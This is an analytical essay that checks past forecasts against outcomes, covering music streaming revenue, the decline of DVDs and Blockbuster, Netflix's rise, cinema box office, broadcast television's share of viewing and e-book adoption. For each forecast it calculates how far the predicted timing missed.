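Jupiter expected American subscriptions to bring in $1.0 billion in 2006, but they brought in $206 million. The RIAA's chairman, Cary Sherman, announced in MusicRow (2016) that they first passed $1 billion in 2015, rising from $800 million to $1.2 billion. Counting from 2001, the last year for which Jupiter had actual figures, Jupiter expected subscriptions to reach $1.0 billion in five years and they took 14, a timing ratio of 2.8. Adjusting for inflation doesn't change the result, since $1.0 billion in 2006 was worth a little under $1.2 billion in 2015.

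Jupiter's forecast for subscriptions was too fast from the start. Jupiter expected $0.2 billion in revenue in 2003, but subscriptions took until 2006 to reach that, 2.5 times as long as forecast. Revenue then stalled, at $201 million in 2007, $221 million in 2008 and $213 million in 2009.

People who judged the forecast during those years reached a conclusion that no longer holds. CBS News' *Steve Jobs A Music Visionary?*, published around 2009, praised Jobs for predicting in 2003 that the public would reject subscriptions. It reported that most of the leading services had closed, changed their business models or become nearly irrelevant. That description was fair at the time, but the article treated an unresolved forecast as a false one. Six years later, subscriptions were bringing in more than five times as much.

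### Owning music or paying for access

Jobs had given his reasons to the record companies while he was negotiating for iTunes. People had bought singles, LPs, cassettes, 8-track tapes and CDs because they wanted to own their music, and he expected them to buy downloads for the same reason. A subscription at $10 a month would cost $1,200 over ten years and leave the listener with nothing when they stopped paying. He called the subscription model "bankrupt". By 2007 he had softened a little, saying "never say never, but customers don't seem to be interested in it" (quoted in Bradley, 2013, *Apple's streaming music problem*).

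His arithmetic was sound for most people. At a dollar a song, $120 a year bought 120 songs to keep, and Americans spent only about $40 a head on recorded music in 2005. The weak point was his reference class, which included only formats that people bought. Listeners had also spent decades with radio, which gave them music without ownership. Once a subscription offered nearly everything on demand, enough people were willing to pay for it. In 2015 the average American subscription brought in $113, close to the $120 he had thought too much, and Apple opened its own subscription service.

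Jobs's forecast for downloads was good. He told Goodell he could see a path to Apple and its competitors together selling a billion tracks a year in the US. He gave no date, but Americans bought just over a billion single tracks in 2008. Like Forrester's Eric Scheirer, he also correctly expected copy protection to fail.

The musician David Bowie had foreseen something closer to streaming. In 2002 he told the New York Times that music would become "like running water or electricity" (Ingram, 2016, *David Bowie Predicted the Future of Music Over a Decade Ago*). He expected an "absolute transformation" within ten years. Streaming brought in 15% of American music revenue in 2012 and became the largest source in 2015. If becoming the largest source counts as the transformation, it took 13 years instead of ten, a ratio of 1.3, which is just inside the range that Fye and colleagues counted as success.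 But the comparison with water was loose enough to fit several outcomes, including free music that earned nobody any money.

Bowie's more specific claims were less accurate. He was "fully confident" that copyright would not exist in ten years, Business Insider reports. Jobs disagreed in 2003. He argued that people would stop investing in creative work if they couldn't profit from it. Copyright survived, and streaming services pay for their catalogues because of it. Bowie also doubted that he would want to be on a label in a few years, yet labels still take much of the money. He was more accurate when he told musicians to prepare for a lot of touring. Live music was worth $34.6 billion worldwide in 2024, more than recorded music's $29.6 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Emerging markets, superfans, and price rises*.

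David Kusek and Gerd Leonhard built their 2005 book, *The Future of Music*, around the comparison with water, imagining music as a utility that people would pay for regularly. They were right about the direction, even though download sales were soaring at the time and American subscriptions earned $149 million a year.

### What streaming needed first

Jupiter thought the struggling services were behind schedule, while Jobs thought the same services were a bad idea. The later growth of subscriptions supports Jupiter, but several things had to change before they could sell.

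Subscription services needed licenses for nearly all of the labels' music. A download store with half the labels can still sell half the music, but a subscriber whose service lacks half the labels has to go elsewhere for the rest. In 2002 Forrester faulted the early services, including pressplay and MusicNet, for not giving listeners what they wanted, starting with music from any label rather than two or three. Even for downloads, Apple needed 18 months to win the labels over. After Universal agreed, Apple still had to approach Universal's biggest artists one by one, because their contracts gave them a say over online sales.

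Rechardt (2025), IFPI's chief lawyer, writes in *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry* that streaming services now offer more than 100 million songs, and credits much of the industry's growth to labels' licensing of new services. IFPI campaigns for strong copyright, so it has an interest in that explanation, but Jupiter had blamed the late launch of subscription services when it cut its forecast.

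Listeners also needed subscriptions to be portable. They could take downloaded songs anywhere on an iPod, but a streaming service was of little use away from a computer until people had phones with fast, affordable mobile data. Forrester saw part of this problem in 2006. It expected only €700 million of its €3.9 billion in European downloads to come from phones, because they were awkward to use, the prices were uncompetitive and few people used the internet on them. Apple released the iPhone the following year. Better phones then removed much of this obstacle, but they helped streaming more than downloads, since people who can stream any song on their phones have less need to store purchased ones.

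Finally, subscriptions had to compete with free copies. Free tiers, which let people stream music with advertisements, gave users of file-sharing services a legal option that was also free. Bradley reported that about 20 million people paid for music subscriptions in 2012, while an estimated 80 million used services with a free version, such as Pandora. Many in the industry disliked free tiers, and Fortune (2016) reported IFPI's complaint of a "value gap", in which listening on free, legal services grew quickly but paid artists and labels too little. In the US in 2015, on-demand streaming with advertisements brought in $385 million, less than a third of subscription revenue. Some free listeners later became subscribers, and others might have paid from the start if no free version had existed. Sales figures do not show how many people were in each group.

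American subscriptions rose from 3.4 million in 2012 to 10.8 million in 2015. Fuller catalogues, better phones and free tiers all spread around the same time, so their separate contributions are hard to measure. Jupiter's forecast for 2006 could have come true only if all three had spread several years earlier.

### Goldman Sachs forecasts the recovery

Music sales were already growing again when the investment bank Goldman Sachs made its forecast. Fortune reported that worldwide sales rose 3.2% in 2015, helped by a 45% increase in streaming revenue. In December 2016, Goldman Sachs analyst Lisa Yang forecast in *Music in the Air* that streaming would bring a second and more profitable "digital revolution" after more than a decade of losses. A naive forecast that extended the trend of the previous ten years would have predicted further decline, so hers was easily better on direction.

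Reports differ on her first figure for 2030. RAIN News' *Goldman Sachs projects massive $34 billion in streaming revenue by 2030* puts the 2016 edition's streaming forecast at $14 billion. The Music Network's *streaming to push music industry value to $41b by 2030* describes the 2017 edition's $34 billion as a 16% increase, which implies an earlier forecast of about $29 billion. The higher figure is more likely, since the lower one would mean that the bank more than doubled its forecast in under a year. Streaming earned just over $22 billion in 2025, so it has already passed the lower figure but would need to grow by about 6% a year to reach the higher one by 2030.

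The 2017 edition is easier to check. It forecast $41 billion for recorded music in 2030, according to PRS for Music. Goldman then raised its forecast several times before lowering it. Gupte (2019), in *Goldman Sachs 'Music in the Air' report*, gives $45 billion. Telangana Today's *Music to buck economic woes, double revenues to $131 bn by 2030* (2022) gives $52.3 billion, $7.5 billion more than the previous year's forecast. In the 2025 edition, the forecast was down to $43.4 billion. We won't know the 2030 total for some years, but we can compare actual growth with the growth these forecasts require from 2025's $31.7 billion.

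| Goldman edition | Recorded music in 2030 | Yearly growth needed after 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $41.0 billion | 5.3% |
| 2019 | $45.0 billion | 7.3% |
| 2022 | $52.3 billion | 10.5% |
| 2025 | $43.4 billion | 6.5% |

Sales grew 6.4% in 2025, so the oldest of these forecasts is on track and the 2022 forecast looks far too high. The bank lowered its forecasts after predicting 8.9% growth for 2024, when the industry grew only 4.8%. Its lowered 2025 forecast of $31.4 billion proved slightly low.

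Several parts of the 2017 total have turned out very differently from the forecast. Goldman expected 847 million paying subscribers in 2030. Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026* (2026) reports 837 million users of paid accounts in 2025, with more than 70 million being added each year. Subscribers are arriving about four years early, but they pay less than expected. Goldman's forecast of $28 billion from subscriptions works out to about $33 per subscriber, while the 2025 figure was about $20. Many of the new subscribers live in poorer countries. Goldman estimates that a user in an emerging market brought in about $8 in 2024, compared with $31 in a developed one.

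Goldman also expected physical media and downloads together to bring in only $0.7 billion a year by 2030, but physical media alone earned $5.3 billion in 2025. Streaming grew 7.7% in 2025 and needs to grow 9% a year to reach $34 billion by 2030. The total revenue Goldman forecast in 2017 is on course largely because physical media held up much better than it expected.

Houghton (2026), in *Goldman Sachs 2026 Music Report*, says that Goldman Sachs raised its growth forecasts in the October 2026 edition of its music report, expecting higher streaming prices, spending by devoted fans and live music to drive revenue. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Goldman Sachs sieht 76 Prozent Wachstum auf knapp 200 Milliarden Dollar Umsatz*, reports that the bank forecast revenue of $198.1 billion for the whole music industry in 2035, only slightly above the $196.8 billion in the previous year's edition.

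### How far sales have recovered

According to IFPI's current figures, worldwide recorded-music revenue fell to a low of $13.1 billion in 2014, then grew every year to $31.7 billion in 2025. Subscriptions brought in 52.4% of the 2025 total. Rechardt writes that the change has exceeded "even the most optimistic predictions". This may be true of predictions made around 2014, but Jupiter had expected American subscription revenue to reach $1 billion nine years earlier than it did.

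The record American revenue of $11.5 billion in 2025 is a wholesale figure, the basis the RIAA now uses, while the 1999 peak is a retail figure. In 2015, when the RIAA published both, wholesale revenue was about 70% of retail. At that ratio, the 2025 figure would be around $16.4 billion at retail, roughly 40% below the 1999 peak of about $28 billion in 2025 dollars. The gap may be nearer a third, since wholesale probably makes up a smaller share of retail spending now than in 2015. RIAA's *2026 Mid-Year Music Industry Revenue Report* (2026) shows that revenue rose 6.9% in the first half of 2026, faster than inflation.

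Forrester expected downloads to rescue the industry, but they peaked early in the 2010s. By 2025, downloads and other minor digital formats brought in only 2.5% of world revenue, according to IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026).

In its 2003 announcement, Forrester used the LP as its example of a dead format. It was right that CDs would collapse. American CD sales fell from $13.2 billion at retail in 2000 to $312 million at wholesale in 2025. But vinyl album sales rose from $14 million in 2005 to $57 million in 2008 and $416 million in 2015. According to the RIAA, they were $1.04 billion at wholesale in 2025, more than three times CD sales. Americans bought 46.8 million vinyl albums that year and 29.5 million CDs.

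None of the forecasts above anticipated this. RIAA chairman Mitch Glazier describes vinyl as both a listening experience and "collectable art", which may explain why it could grow alongside streaming. People no longer needed a record to hear the music, so those who bought one were paying for the object. CDs may be starting to benefit too. Their American sales, like vinyl's, grew by more than 10% in the first half of 2026.

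## Film and television: forecasts about discs, rental shops, cinemas and cable

Forrester's 2003 report on the end of the CD also covered films. Its principal analyst, Josh Bernoff, said the film industry's problems were three years behind the music industry's, so studio executives had a chance to learn from the labels. Forrester expected on-demand films to earn $1.4 billion by 2005 and take close to 15% of the rental business. It expected revenue from DVDs and tapes to fall by 10% between 2006 and 2008, and the shift to "wreak havoc" with Tower Records, which sold mostly music, and Blockbuster, the largest video-rental chain. Most of this eventually happened, but on-demand films arrived later than forecast and had little to do with the first fall in disc revenue.

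### Disc revenue fell on schedule

The Digital Entertainment Group (DEG), a Hollywood trade body, publishes yearly figures for American spending on films at home. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Digital TV News' *DEG Releases Year-End 2010 Home Entertainment Report* (2011) and include rentals and purchases. The digital column covers video on demand and paid downloads.

| Year | DVDs and tapes | Blu-ray and similar discs | Digital | Total |
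|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 20.7 |
| 2004 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 21.8 |
| 2005 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 21.7 |
| 2006 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 21.6 |
| 2007 | 19.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 21.4 |
| 2008 | 18.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 21.0 |
| 2009 | 15.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 19.4 |
| 2010 | 14.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 18.8 |

Forrester was almost exactly right about DVDs and tapes, whose revenue fell by 10.2% between 2006 and 2008. This was a good forecast, because in 2003 that revenue was growing by well over $1 billion a year. Extending the 1999 to 2003 trend in a straight line gives about $29 billion for 2008, which is more than $10 billion too high. The fall was 6% including Blu-ray discs, which went on sale in 2006.

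The match holds on both the original and the revised figures. The DEG later lowered its estimates for every year since 2001, and Fritz (2010) reported that this cut the 2008 total for spending from $22.4 billion to $21.0 billion. On the older figures, reported in TheWrap's *DVD Sales Way Down; High-Def Slow to Rescue*, DVD revenue fell from $24.1 billion to $21.6 billion, again about 10%.

The on-demand forecasts did much worse. Digital revenue was $0.8 billion in 2005 and did not pass the forecast $1.4 billion until 2008. That took five years from the forecast instead of two, a timing ratio of 2.5. Even the $0.8 billion probably overstates revenue from on-demand films. The DEG's digital figure was already $0.6 billion in 1999, so much of it must have been older pay-per-view, in which a cable company showed a film at set times.

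Digital took about as long to reach 15% of rentals. Americans spent $6.5 billion on renting DVDs in 2005, according to Digital TV News' *DEG Year-End 2006 Home Entertainment Sales Update* (2007). Even if all digital revenue had come from rentals, digital's share of rentals that year would have been about 11%. By 2009 video on demand alone had roughly 19%, so digital passed 15% in 2008 or 2009, a timing ratio of 2.5 or 3.

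On-demand films therefore can't have caused much of the fall in disc revenue. DVD and tape revenue dropped by $2.1 billion between 2006 and 2008, while digital revenue grew by $0.6 billion. TheWrap blamed full shelves at home, video games and the internet. The recession that began at the end of 2007 probably contributed too. Forrester was right about the size and timing of the fall but mostly wrong about its cause, as it had been with the rise in music sales in 2004.

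Other forecasters had trouble seeing the peak in DVD sales even when it was near. In 2005 Reuters reported that the research firm In-Stat thought worldwide sales were near their peak, while a rival, Adams Media Research, expected them to grow 9% in 2006. American DVD sales grew about 2% that year, from $16.3 billion to $16.6 billion, and then fell. In-Stat was right about the peak, although it attributed it to downloads and video on demand, which were still tiny. In June 2008, after the decline had begun, the Entertainment Merchants Association, a trade body for video retailers, forecast that home-video spending would rise 7% between 2007 and 2012, according to World Screen's *Modest Gains Expected in Home-Video Market*. By 2010, spending as measured by the DEG was 12% below its 2007 level, even including digital revenue.

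Forrester had been much further off in March 2001. In *Digital Cinema And Cable Video On-Demand Will Transform Movie Distribution*, Eric Scheirer, who had forecast the labels' losses six months earlier, said that the internet would "never be an important venue" for mainstream films and that cable video on demand would win instead. He expected cable to start drastically reducing tape and DVD rentals in 2003 or 2004, and to cut home video's share of studio revenue from 65% to 40% by 2006. In 2006, Americans spent $23 billion on DVDs and only $982 million on all films on demand, including internet ones, according to Supermarket News (2007).

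Scheirer dismissed the internet because people prefer to watch films on televisions rather than PCs. He was right about that preference, and it explains why early internet film services struggled. But he treated a limitation of the equipment as permanent. Once televisions could connect to the internet, the same preference helped Netflix.

### From the rental shop to Netflix

Tower Records filed for bankruptcy in 2004 and again in 2006, when it closed its American shops. Blockbuster filed in September 2010, seven years after Forrester's warning. Forrester gave no date for either failure, so it gets credit for predicting the failures but not their timing. Blogcritics reported that Forrester also expected Wal-Mart and Best Buy to survive by using their disc shelves for media devices. Both chains survived.

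Blockbuster's executives had considered video on demand and decided it would not grow big enough to matter, according to Cablefax. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Blockbuster clings to its DVDs and rentals* described the company as betting on "a revolution delayed". For several years Blockbuster's forecast was better than Forrester's. The studios had little reason to hurry, since they made a gross profit of about $15 on each DVD sold, which cable could not match. They therefore held films back from video on demand until some weeks after the disc came out. In Demand, which supplied on-demand films to cable companies, found that in 2003 people bought films with a 30-day delay twice as often as films with a 45-day delay. It had an interest in shorter delays, though, and the two groups of films may have differed in other ways.

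Blockbuster wrongly assumed that if people kept renting discs, they would keep going to shops for them. Netflix sent the same discs by post for a monthly fee. By 2007, such online subscription services had 25% of the American rental market, or about $2 billion, while shops had 73%. That $2 billion was already more than the $1.3 billion that all digital films brought in that year. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that the closure of hundreds of Blockbuster shops after the company's bankruptcy helped cut rental revenue from physical stores by 29% in the third quarter of 2011. Store rentals fell from $1.6 billion in 2011 to $170 million in the first half of 2018, according to Statista (2018).

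Netflix began streaming in 2007, and in 2008 it made a deal to stream films from Starz, a cable channel that held rights to Sony and Disney films. Engadget's *CE Oh no he didn't!* (2010) puts the price at an estimated $25 million, very little by the standards of cable licensing, and says that renewal could cost up to $250 million a year. The deal gave Netflix a large catalogue before the studios had worked out what streaming rights were worth. In music, by contrast, the labels' reluctance to license their catalogues held back subscriptions for years.

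Jeff Bewkes, the chief executive of Time Warner, which owned the Warner Bros. studio and HBO, thought Netflix's growth would not last. In December 2010 he compared the company to the Albanian army, asking whether it was "going to take over the world", and said he didn't think so. He argued that Netflix had grown during a period of experimentation that was ending, and that it lacked the money to compete with the established media companies, as TheWrap's *Jeff Bewkes on Netflix?* reported. A year later, according to Home Media Magazine, he was still arguing that an $8-a-month service offered studios very thin margins, and that letting it have hit films and programmes too early would hurt disc sales, pay television and reruns, which earned studios more.

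Bewkes was right about the licences. The cheap Starz deal ended in 2012, and the studios later kept much of their best material for themselves. But he misjudged what Netflix would do next. It used its subscribers' fees to make its own programmes, which no studio could withdraw. Disney opened its own streaming service in 2019, and Warner, NBCUniversal and Paramount followed over the next two years. By the end of 2025 Netflix had more than 325 million paid subscribers, and its revenue in the last quarter was $12.05 billion, according to S&P Global (2026).

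In December 2025 the company that had inherited Bewkes's studio and HBO agreed to sell both to Netflix, but Netflix withdrew after Paramount made a higher offer for the whole company. Paramount's $81 billion takeover closed in October 2026 (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*). Bewkes gave no date or number, so his forecast has no timing ratio, but its direction was badly wrong.

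### How much piracy mattered

Around 2000, piracy was the most discussed threat to film. Forrester had judged film safer than music, partly because Scheirer thought people had little urge to collect films. Film did prove safer in the short run. By 2003, one in five young file sharers had downloaded a feature film, according to Forrester's survey. But spending on films at home rose by half between 2000 and 2004, from $14.5 billion to $21.8 billion, while music sales fell 14%.

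Scheirer's reason was wrong, though, because people turned out to like collecting films. DVD purchases grew from $1.9 billion in 2000 to $16.6 billion in 2006, while DVD rentals reached only $7.5 billion. The studios had found a format that people wanted to own, as record labels had with CDs.

DVD sales fell in 2008 while rental revenue stayed flat at $7.5 billion. Studios and analysts blamed piracy for the fall, International Business Times reported, but someone who can get films free has at least as much reason to stop renting as to stop buying. A shift from buying films to renting them, in a recession and with Netflix offering unlimited discs for a fixed fee, fits the figures better. This evidence is indirect, because the people who downloaded films may have been mostly buyers, and piracy may still have caused a smaller part of the loss.

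Disney expanded its licensing to Netflix in December 2010. *The Netflix War, Starring Bewkes and Iger* (Peers, 2010) attributed this to chief executive Robert Iger's belief that new legal outlets would bring in revenue and prevent piracy. If Iger was right, the warnings about piracy became less accurate partly because they encouraged Disney to offer legal alternatives.

### How far film ran behind music

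Whether Bernoff's three-year delay was accurate depends on what counts as the problem. American music sales peaked in 1999 and spending on films at home peaked in 2004, a gap of five years. The declines that followed were fairly similar: five years after their peaks, music had lost 15% of its sales and home video 11%, before adjusting for inflation. The gap was longer than Bernoff expected because the DVD boom, which he knew about, was still strong enough to offset the decline of tape.

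The gap between film and music then narrowed. Streaming became the largest source of American music revenue in 2015, and video subscriptions passed sales of DVDs and Blu-ray discs in 2016, according to Statista's *Streaming Dominates U.S. Home Entertainment Spending*. Film caught up partly because it largely skipped paid downloads, a stage that lasted a decade in music. In 2010, Americans spent $683 million on downloads of films and programmes, under 4% of home-video spending, while downloads made up roughly a third of music sales.

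By 2015 short-range forecasts were easy. In June of that year the accounting firm PwC forecast that downloads and streaming would earn $9.5 billion in 2015 and overtake the $7.8 billion that people spent on buying and renting discs (reported in Snyder, 2015, *Streaming is about to beat DVD sales for the first time*). Revenues from the two were already so close that anyone extending the trends would have forecast much the same.

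Home viewing has since become a far larger business than discs ever were. Americans spent $62.2 billion on it in 2025, including $870 million on disc purchases, according to Luminate's *Is DVD the New Vinyl?*. After inflation, that total is about two-thirds above the 2004 peak, whereas recorded music is still well below its own peak. The comparison makes film look better than it should, because subscriptions now pay for many television series that households used to get through cable. Still, Forrester was right in 2003 that on-demand services would create new revenue for film companies and eventually make the disc obsolete for most people.

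### Spielberg, Lucas and the cinemas

In June 2013 the directors Steven Spielberg and George Lucas warned film students at the University of Southern California that the film industry was heading for trouble. Spielberg forecast an "implosion" in which three to six very expensive films would fail and "change the paradigm". Cinemas would then charge different prices for different films, such as $25 for the next *Iron Man* and $7 for *Lincoln* (The Washington Times, 2013). Lucas thought a ticket might one day cost $50 or even $150, like a seat on Broadway, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Minions! Did You See How Much a Movie Ticket Might Cost*. They also expected fewer cinemas, according to *Steven Spielberg and George Lucas warn of movie industry 'implosion'* (Walker, 2013).

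The expensive failures came within weeks. Grantland's *My Grand Proclamation About the ‘Death’ of the Blockbuster* describes a summer of them, including *After Earth*, which ended Will Smith's run of films that opened at number one. But this was the easy part of the forecast, because studios released 13 films with budgets above $100 million between 1 May and 4 July that year, and several were likely to lose money.

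Nothing like the predicted consequence followed. The studios kept making very expensive films, and the biggest American hits of 2025 included *A Minecraft Movie*, *Lilo & Stitch* and *Superman*. In a separate analysis, S&P Global (2026) estimated that the 2025 films of six large studios would make a profit overall, with *Zootopia 2* alone clearing $1.34 billion. Amazon's film studio was an exception. The average American ticket cost $11.31 in 2025, according to The Numbers' *Domestic Theatrical Market Summary for 2025*, less than half the price Spielberg suggested for a blockbuster and less than a quarter of Lucas's lower figure. Spielberg said "eventually", so his forecast is strictly still unresolved, and the studios' continued survival cannot disprove it.

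Lucas and Spielberg forecast fewer cinemas, and the number did fall. OPB's *Hollywood's summer box office is glowing* (2026) reports that North America had 44,283 screens at the end of 2019 and that more than 7,000 of them had closed for good by the end of 2025. But they closed because of the pandemic, which neither man had forecast.

Separating the pandemic's effect on cinemas from streaming's is harder, but the years before 2020 help. Box office takings in the US and Canada were $10.6 billion in 2009 and $11.4 billion in 2019. After inflation, that is a fall of about 10% over a decade in which streaming grew from almost nothing into the main way of paying for films at home. At that rate, takings in 2025 would have been about 6% below 2019 after inflation. They were actually $9.05 billion (Whitten, *Disney dominated the 2025 box office*), which is 21% below 2019 before inflation and about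 37% below after it. On this rough reckoning, streaming's gradual effect accounts for perhaps a sixth of the fall since 2019, and the rest came with the pandemic.

Part of the pandemic's effect on cinemas came through streaming. People who stayed at home for a year subscribed to new services, and the Los Angeles Times, in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review, said the pandemic had "turbocharged" streaming and changed cinemagoing habits. A shortage of films also kept takings down, particularly in 2024, according to Screen Daily.

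Cinema takings rebounded in 2026 even though streaming had not declined, which suggests that the shortage mattered a good deal. By 15 November, takings in the US and Canada had reached $8.76 billion, 20% more than at the same point in 2025 and less than 10% behind 2019, according to Inquisitr's *North American theaters reach $8.76 billion, 20% ahead of 2025* (2026). Variety and others expected the year to pass $10 billion for the first time since 2019.

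Higher prices account for part of the recovery. Cinemas sold about 780 million tickets in all of 2025, fewer than the 795.9 million they had sold by mid-August in 2019.

### Broadcast television and the year 2030

Reed Hastings, then chief executive of Netflix, said in Mexico in November 2014 that the age of broadcast television would "probably last until 2030". He compared it to the horse, which was good until people had cars. Advanced Television's *Netflix chief* (2014) reported the forecast under a headline with broadcast television "extinct" by 2030. Hastings had an obvious interest in the forecast, but Display Daily's *Netflix Sees Changes in the TV Landscape Emerging* traces the date to a survey of 50 television experts by Cisco, which makes equipment for internet networks.

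Since 2021, the audience-measurement firm Nielsen has published the share of American viewing that goes to each type of television. The table compares figures for August 2021 from The Hollywood Reporter with figures for August 2026 from Rijo (2026), *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge*. The streaming total includes the YouTube and Netflix figures.

| Share of US television viewing | August 2021 | August 2026 |
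|---|---|---|
| Streaming | 28% | 49.6% |
| – YouTube | 6% | 15.8% |
| – Netflix | 7% | 7.7% |
| Cable | 38% | 18.9% |
| Broadcast | 24% | 17.5% |
| Other, including games and discs | 10% | 14.0% |

Broadcast television is declining but is very unlikely to be extinct by 2030. If it keeps losing viewers at the pace of the last five years, it will still have about 12% of viewing in August 2030. August is a weak month for broadcast because the American football season has not begun. NewscastStudio's *Broadcast TV grows viewership in October, fueled by football and fall dramas* (2025) reported a 22.9% share for October 2025, during the season. The forecast is still unresolved after 12 of its 16 years, so its minimum timing ratio is 0.75.

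His forecast does better on a looser reading, in which the "age" of broadcast television ended when streaming overtook ordinary channels. That had happened by mid-2025, when streaming had more viewing than broadcast and cable combined, according to *Broadcast TV in no man's land as younger viewers flock to streaming* (Bauder, 2025). It took 11 years instead of 16, a ratio of about 0.7, so on this reading he was too cautious. His wording, like Bowie's comparison of music to water, is vague enough to support either score.

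Hastings also predicted the end of broadcast television, which was less vulnerable than cable. Cable's share of viewing halved in five years, while broadcast's fell by about a quarter. Cable reached about 100 million American homes in 2014, according to Digital TV Europe's *Netflix boss predicts the end of broadcast TV*. Viewing is an imperfect guide to how many households still pay for cable, because a family can keep its subscription for the sport and stream everything else. Broadcasters held on better partly because they carry so much live sport, which Hastings's comparison with the horse did not account for. In 2013 he had forecast that internet television would replace channels with fixed schedules, and cable's decline fits that forecast well.

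In August 2026 MediaPost's *Why Nielsen Keeps Publishing 'The Gouge'* (2026) accused Nielsen of knowingly overstating streaming's share in the months when advertisers buy much of their television time. Nielsen says the shares do not reflect the ratings that advertisers trade on. It plans to change its method starting with the September figures, which will not be comparable with earlier ones. A correction might take streaming further below half, but only an enormous one would put cable back ahead of streaming.

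Almost half of streaming's gain since 2021 went to YouTube, which now has twice Netflix's share of viewing and more than Disney, Paramount, Peacock and Warner's services combined. Netflix's share has barely moved. Scheirer had thought film safer than music partly because few amateurs could make a film. He was right about that, but amateurs took viewers away from the studios with other kinds of video, which people watched on their televisions.

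## E-books: the forecast that print would be overtaken

Forecasters have twice expected e-books to overtake printed books, first around 2000 and again after Amazon released the Kindle in 2007. Most of the dates they gave have passed, and print is still far ahead. In 2025, print brought in 76.3% of American publishers' revenue from consumer books, which exclude textbooks and professional works, according to the Association of American Publishers' *AAP StatShot Annual Report*. E-books brought in about a tenth. By comparison, disc purchases made up little more than 1% of what Americans spent that year on watching films and programmes at home.

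### Before the Kindle

In March 2000 Andersen Consulting (now Accenture) presented a study of e-books at the publishers' association's annual meeting. *AAP Names Task Force To Create E-book Standards* (Milliot, 2000) reports that the study estimated consumers would spend $2.3 billion on e-books in 2005, and perhaps as much as $3.4 billion, while the number of reading devices would rise from 30,000 to 28 million. The publishers in the audience rightly doubted the revenue figures. The association later estimated e-book sales for 2005 at $43.8 million (*Digital Learning*, 2010). That is publishers' revenue, and consumers may have spent up to twice as much, but even then Andersen's lower forecast was about 26 times too high.

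Of the more than 600 consumers Andersen interviewed, more than half of those aged 15 to 55 said they would use digital devices for entertainment "under the right conditions" (Accenture, *U.S. Market for Digital Music, Video and Books*, 2000). The conditions included a wide choice of titles and little risk that the device would soon be obsolete, and no e-book seller met them by 2005. The forecast came true late, after the Kindle came closer to meeting the conditions. American e-book sales passed $2.3 billion in 2011 or 2012, a timing ratio of 2.2 to 2.4.

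Andersen's forecast that 70% of e-book revenue would be additional to print revenue, with the rest replacing it, held up well. Between 2008 and 2012, e-book revenue rose by about $3.0 billion while print revenue fell by $1.1 billion, according to Publishers Weekly's *The E-book Boom Years* (2013), so about 63% of the new e-book revenue was additional. This comparison is rough, because the recession and the closure of the Borders bookshop chain would have cut print sales anyway.

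In 2000, Microsoft published a timeline of forecasts in an advertisement for Reader, its e-book software. Salon's *Palm reading* (2000) described the timeline, and *Microsoft predictions for ebooks in 2010* (2010) reprints it. Microsoft forecast that sales of e-books and electronic periodicals would top $1 billion in 2005, that e-books would begin to outsell printed books in most countries in 2008, and that they would make up 90% of titles sold by 2020. American e-book sales alone passed $1 billion in 2011, a timing ratio of about 2.2. The 2008 forecast has not come true after 26 years, and Microsoft allowed eight, so its ratio is at least 3.25. Dick Brass, a Microsoft executive who presented such a timeline, conceded that it might be aggressive and that the change could take 30, 40 or 50 years, according to LISNews.

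Microsoft forecast e-readers and e-book prices much more accurately than it forecast how many people would prefer e-books to paper. It expected popular e-readers in 2010 to weigh eight ounces and cost less than $100. The cheapest Kindle that year weighed 8.5 ounces and cost $139. Microsoft also expected new bestsellers to cost $8 to $10 as e-books in 2008, close to what Amazon charged.

Some forecasters were more sceptical. Forrester's report "Books Unbound" forecast only $251 million from e-books in five years. Its analyst Daniel O'Brien thought the drawbacks of reading on screen would put off "all but the most motivated readers", according to ClickZ's *eBooks Will Fall to Multichannel Publishing*. That forecast was still about five times too high. The investment bank Veronis Suhler did best. It expected no dramatic growth in consumer e-books through 2004, and thought the internet would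 matter mainly as a place to order printed books, according to *Two Studies See Healthy Book Market Ahead* (Milliot, 2000). By 2025 online retail was American publishers' largest sales channel, worth $12.3 billion against $6.7 billion for physical shops.

### PwC's moving date

PwC made the most prominent forecasts of the second wave. In 2012 it forecast that e-books would make up half of American consumer spending on books by 2016, according to paidContent's *What will the global e-book market look like by 2016?*. In 2013 it forecast that e-books would overtake print in 2017, earning $8.2 billion of a $16.1 billion total, according to paidContent's *PwC* (2013). In 2014 a PwC consultant told Publishers Weekly that consumer books would reach a "tipping point" in 2018. The predicted date was four years away each time.

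E-books' share of American consumer-book revenue peaked at 21.4% in 2013 and fell to 12.8% in 2017, according to Publishers Weekly's *Trade Remained Publishing's Brightest Spot in 2017* (2018). PwC had originally forecast that the share would reach half in 2016, but it was about 14% that year. Publishers Weekly's *2017 Sales Had Small Decline* reported e-book sales of $2.05 billion in 2017, a quarter of PwC's forecast.

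PwC's forecast for the whole market was almost exact, since consumer books earned $15.95 billion in 2017. PwC was wrong only about how the money would divide between formats. Its figures implied that print revenue would fall by a third in five years, but revenue from everything except e-books rose from about $12 billion in 2012 to $13.9 billion in 2017.

PwC similarly forecast in 2014 that British e-book sales would grow from £380 million to £1 billion by 2018 and overtake sales of printed books, which would fall to £912 million (*Consumer ebook market set to almost triple over next four years*, 2014). Instead, British consumer e-book sales fell 17% in 2016, while sales of physical books rose 8% (Earls, *Has the print book trumped digital?*).

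Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further than PwC. Oxford University Press's *Will print die?* quotes him as saying in late 2012, "Babies born today will probably never read anything in print". Those children are now about 14. Publishers Weekly's *Children's/YA Sales Rose 13% in 2012* reports that e-books made up 12.6% of American sales of children's and young adult books that year. Its *Trade Sales Were Mixed in 2025* puts e-books and digital audio together at 7.7% of children's publishers' sales in 2025. The two counts cover somewhat different groups of publishers, but the digital share was low in both years and shows no sign of the change Horowitz expected.

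### Extending the early growth

PwC made its forecast after four years of rapid growth in American e-book sales, which rose from $64 million in 2008 to $291 million in 2009, $869 million in 2010, $2.11 billion in 2011 and $3.04 billion in 2012. The yearly growth rates were 354%, 198%, 142% and 44%.

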